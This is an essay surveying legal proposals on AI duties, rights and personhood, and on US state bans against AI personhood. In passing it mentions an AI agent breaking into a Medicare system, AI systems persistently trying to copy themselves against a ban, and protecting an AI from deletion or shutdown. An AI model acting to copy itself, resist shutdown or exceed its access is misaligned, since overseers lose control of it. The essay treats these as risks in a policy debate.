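An AI system could have duties without owning anything. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when users request them. But telling an AI system to follow the law is, in O'Keefe's comparison, a bit like telling a cow to follow it, because laws impose duties on persons.

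A legislature could avoid that difficulty by requiring developers to build agents that refuse to do anything that would be illegal for a human. The duty would fall on the developer, so none of the bans would prevent it. Utah's ban might prevent a legislature from placing the duty on the AI system itself, because it defines legal personhood as including "obligations" as well as rights. Either version might have stopped the Medicare agent, if the agent had recognised that it was breaking in. But training an AI system to obey the law can fail in the same ways as training it to obey instructions, so somebody still has to pay when it fails.

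Leibo and colleagues would let lawmakers choose a different bundle of rights and duties for each kind of AI system, which could include "sanctionability without suffrage". The ownerless agent might need only an official address and assets that a court could seize. They also imagine a family that has consulted an AI version of a dead grandmother for decades and feels a duty to care for it, much as Māori communities do for the Whanganui River. Protecting that system from deletion might matter more than making it liable. This approach avoids arguments about what AI systems are, but somebody would have to decide which bundle each system gets, and developers would lobby for plenty of rights and few duties.

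Alexander and colleagues think lawmakers will have to choose between giving AI systems a company's kind of personhood and giving them a human being's. Human personhood comes with legal identity, which people normally receive when their birth is registered and which brings basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. They accept that treating today's AI systems as objects is manageable, but expect it to produce contradictory law if future systems act like people, for instance when someone wants to leave an inheritance to a companion robot or set it free. They tentatively favour legal identity for some advanced systems, provided a court can tell one system from another.

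Evidence that an AI system has a life to protect would be a stronger reason to grant it a right to life than a contradiction in the law. Legislators could deal with the inheritance by allowing a trust, as they do for pets. The argument would be much stronger if AI systems turned out to be conscious, because treating them as property could then be a grave wrong even if the law were consistent.

Giving AI systems a legal identity also raises the fear that nobody could switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* replies that courts already balance one person's rights against other people's safety, and that an off-switch would be at least as feasible with AI rights as without them. That is plausible for a temporary shutdown. American officials may already seize dangerous food before holding a hearing, and an AI system, unlike a human, can start again unharmed after a pause. A judge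 could then decide whether to allow permanent deletion. The rule would need to let engineers act immediately, because a dangerous system could do a lot of damage while a court considered a request.

### The case against giving AI systems rights

A developer can copy an AI system in minutes, while raising a new adult takes eighteen years. If each copy could own property and sue, one company could quickly create a million new litigants. If the copies could also vote, the company could decide elections. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to copy themselves, but that rule would be hardest to enforce against systems that persistently tried to break it.

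An AI system that owned itself could also save indefinitely, and for purposes that no human shared. If it invested $1 million at 5 percent a year above inflation and never spent anything, it would have about $130 million after a century and $17 billion after two. Human fortunes usually shrink as people spend them and divide them among heirs. Companies can also last for centuries, but people own them. Charitable foundations have no owners, but they have human trustees and must serve a public purpose.

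Rights for AI systems would also weaken the case for making developers pay for the harm their systems cause. It is fair to hold a developer liable for a system it can retrain, restrict and switch off. If the law took those powers away, the developer could reasonably object to paying for what the system did next. A legislature could keep the developer liable, but then few developers would agree to free a system. If the legislature released developers from liability, victims would depend on the system's own savings for compensation.

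If giving AI systems rights turned out to be a mistake, it would be difficult to reverse. Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights might create a "point of no return", but they expect people to unite against AI systems that did something frightening. That would work only if the danger were obvious and people could still act on it. By then AI systems might own the houses people rent and employ millions of voters, so abolishing AI rights would hurt humans too.

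These are strong reasons not to grant AI systems broad property rights now, but much weaker objections to registering AI agents or seizing an ownerless agent's funds, because neither measure lets an AI system build up its own wealth.

### How hard would the bans be to undo?

Most of the more modest proposals are compatible with the strictest ban.

| Proposal | Does it help if nobody can find an owner? | Would Utah's ban block it? |
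|---|---|---|
| Make companies liable for AI agents as they are for employees | No | No |
| Register agents and cut off unregistered ones | Yes, by stopping the agent | No |
| Require developers to build agents that obey the law | Partly, by preventing some harm | No |
| Create human-owned companies run by AI | Only if the agent uses a registered company | Probably not |
| Put legal duties on the AI system itself | Only if it has assets | Probably |
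| Let AI systems own property and make contracts | Only if it has assets | Yes |
| Give AI systems legal identity | Only if it has assets | Yes |

Utah's legislature could remove the obstacle in the last three rows by an ordinary vote. In the meantime, a ban prevents judges from changing the law gradually. Without one, a court could recognise a single right in an unusual case, and later courts could extend or reject it as they saw the results.

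So far that loss is small, because no American court is known to have come close to recognising an AI system as a person. The ban could matter more if an AI agent with no owner harmed someone. A Utah judge who wanted to pay the victim from the agent's funds might hesitate, because that could mean recognising an "obligation" of the AI system. The legislature could prevent this by adding a sentence that preserves courts' power to seize assets.

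Alexander and Simon compare Ohio's bill to a hypothetical eighteenth-century law setting a permanent speed limit of 10 miles an hour for all wheeled transport. Britain's Parliament passed a similar law in 1865, which limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour, and to 2 in towns. It raised the limit to 14 in 1896, after cars had arrived and their supporters had campaigned for the change. Legislatures do replace outdated laws, but usually after the laws have begun to harm someone with influence. A company that wanted to operate through AI persons could lobby for repeal, but an AI system that deserved protection for its own sake would depend on humans to campaign for it.

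Tony Rost worries in The Regulatory Review that a ban could discourage research it does not forbid, as the Dickey Amendment of 1996 did for research on gun violence. The history supports part of his argument. The shortage of research money lasted 24 years, and Congress ended it in its 2020 budget without repealing the amendment, so the caution of officials at the Centers for Disease Control had mattered more than the amendment's wording.

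But Congress had given those officials a concrete reason for caution. In 1996 it also cut $2.6 million from the agency's budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun injury research the year before. No state has taken comparable action against research on AI minds. Anthropic published its study of emotion-like representations in April 2026, when three of the bans were already in force. The closest parallel would be if a public university in Ohio dropped a project on AI consciousness because it feared losing state funding. That could happen if Ohio enacted its proposed declaration that AI systems are not sentient, but there is no evidence that it has happened in the four states with bans, none of which made such a declaration.

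A state would probably find it harder to withdraw rights from AI systems than to repeal a ban. American courts treat corporations as "persons" whose property the Constitution protects. If they treated AI systems the same way, a state that withdrew the systems' rights could not simply confiscate their property. Salib and Goldstein would still rather grant rights too early than too late, because they think weak systems could do little harm with those rights. A state that wanted to test their theory could grant the rights for a fixed term, cap what each system may own, and specify in advance who receives the property when the term ends.
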